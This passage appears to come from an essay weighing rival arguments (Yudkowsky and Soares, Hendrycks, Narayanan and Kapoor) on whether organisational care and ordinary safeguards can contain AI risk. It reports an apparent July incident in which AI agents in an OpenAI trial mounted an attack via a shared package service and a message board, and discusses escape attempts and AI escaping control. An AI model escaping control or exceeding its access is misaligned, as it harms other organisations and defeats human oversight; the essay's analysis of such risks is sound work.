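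Small accidents could still prompt people to act before then, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it. In *Will there be warning shots?* they predict that people will treat each slightly more competent escape attempt as old news. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists the conditions a warning must meet to get an adequate response, such as happening at all and happening early enough for people to react. It finds it quite plausible that no warning will meet them all.

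July's attack was a partial test of this. OpenAI's response was better than OceanGate's, but the company had already missed several smaller warnings.

### The case for better organisations

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues have argued that careless organisations are one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk, alongside malicious users, competitive races and AI systems that escape control. They accept that accidents are hard to avoid even when everyone is competent and means well, but think organisations can make catastrophe less likely, for example with outside testers who try to break a system, several different layers of defence, and strong information security.

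The industrial evidence fits this position. If neglect and ignored warnings help to cause accidents, correcting them should prevent some, and the long fall in airline deaths suggests that sustained effort can work. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require organisations to become perfect. If better inspection cut the chance of missing a dangerous program from 50% to 10%, and the other steps leading to harm stayed equally likely, the risk from that route would fall by four-fifths.

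Yudkowsky and Soares reply that industries such as aviation became safe by learning from fatal crashes, and that even the more careful AI companies fall far short. They single out Anthropic, which they say changes its voluntary safety commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them. If they are right that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, no amount of inspection would make one safe to build. A well-run organisation would still be valuable because it would be more likely to find this out and stop.

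### The case for ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI in roughly the same ways as they control other powerful technologies, such as electricity. Companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, once competed by neglecting safety, because other people suffered much of the harm. This ended when regulators made companies pay for that harm. Engineers can also use many controls besides training a model to behave well, such as audits, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires.

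They are sceptical of the paperclip story for similar reasons. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They call long training on one simple objective a notorious source of such failures, and expect agents built that way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world.

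The events of July support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the attack. Least privilege would have kept the shared package service off the open internet, and routine monitoring would have exposed the message board. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment, after a system has passed its early trials, and this attack happened during a trial. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, so they were ineffective as well as dangerous.

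The claim that accidents are mostly local also needs qualification. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power, where countries had no reason to race because each would suffer from its own accidents. This reasoning applies well to a pump plant, but less well to an agent whose mistakes affect another company's servers. Nuclear accidents are not always local either, since Chernobyl's fallout crossed several borders.

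Their critics mostly attack the comparison. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

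Another of the six is about what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category, because research may show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks lower priority. Astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by watching the asteroid more closely, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who wants to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research, and they support early-warning systems and whistleblower protection whichever side is right. They disagree with their critics about measures such as restricting who may build powerful models, which they think would concentrate power and make everyone depend on a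 few points of failure.

Evidence alone may not end the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor write on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that two contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them.

### Whether reckless companies are too incompetent to matter

If careless companies always fell behind, careful ones would end up with the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of this in self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had its licence revoked and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, was still facing lawsuits when they wrote.

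In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea in the title with two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down the flaws in the 737 MAX's flight software. Both companies paid heavily but are still very large. They think cutting corners often helps a company get a better product to market sooner and more cheaply.

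Each side has picked a few companies whose fate it already knew, so neither has shown what usually happens. The examples fit a pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor describe elsewhere in their essay. Markets punish a company when people can trace the harm to its product, as with a car crash, but not when the cause is hard to establish, as with social media. Volkswagen's extra fumes harmed people who could not trace them to a particular car. Boeing fits less well, because investigators traced the crashes to its software. However, airlines had few other suppliers of large jets.

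Cruise lost its licence and Uber lost its self-driving unit only after their cars had hurt people, so the market removed careless companies too late to prevent the harm. That delay is tolerable for car crashes, but timing matters more for AI. July's attack already lets us answer the basic question, because OpenAI is one of the most capable developers in the world.
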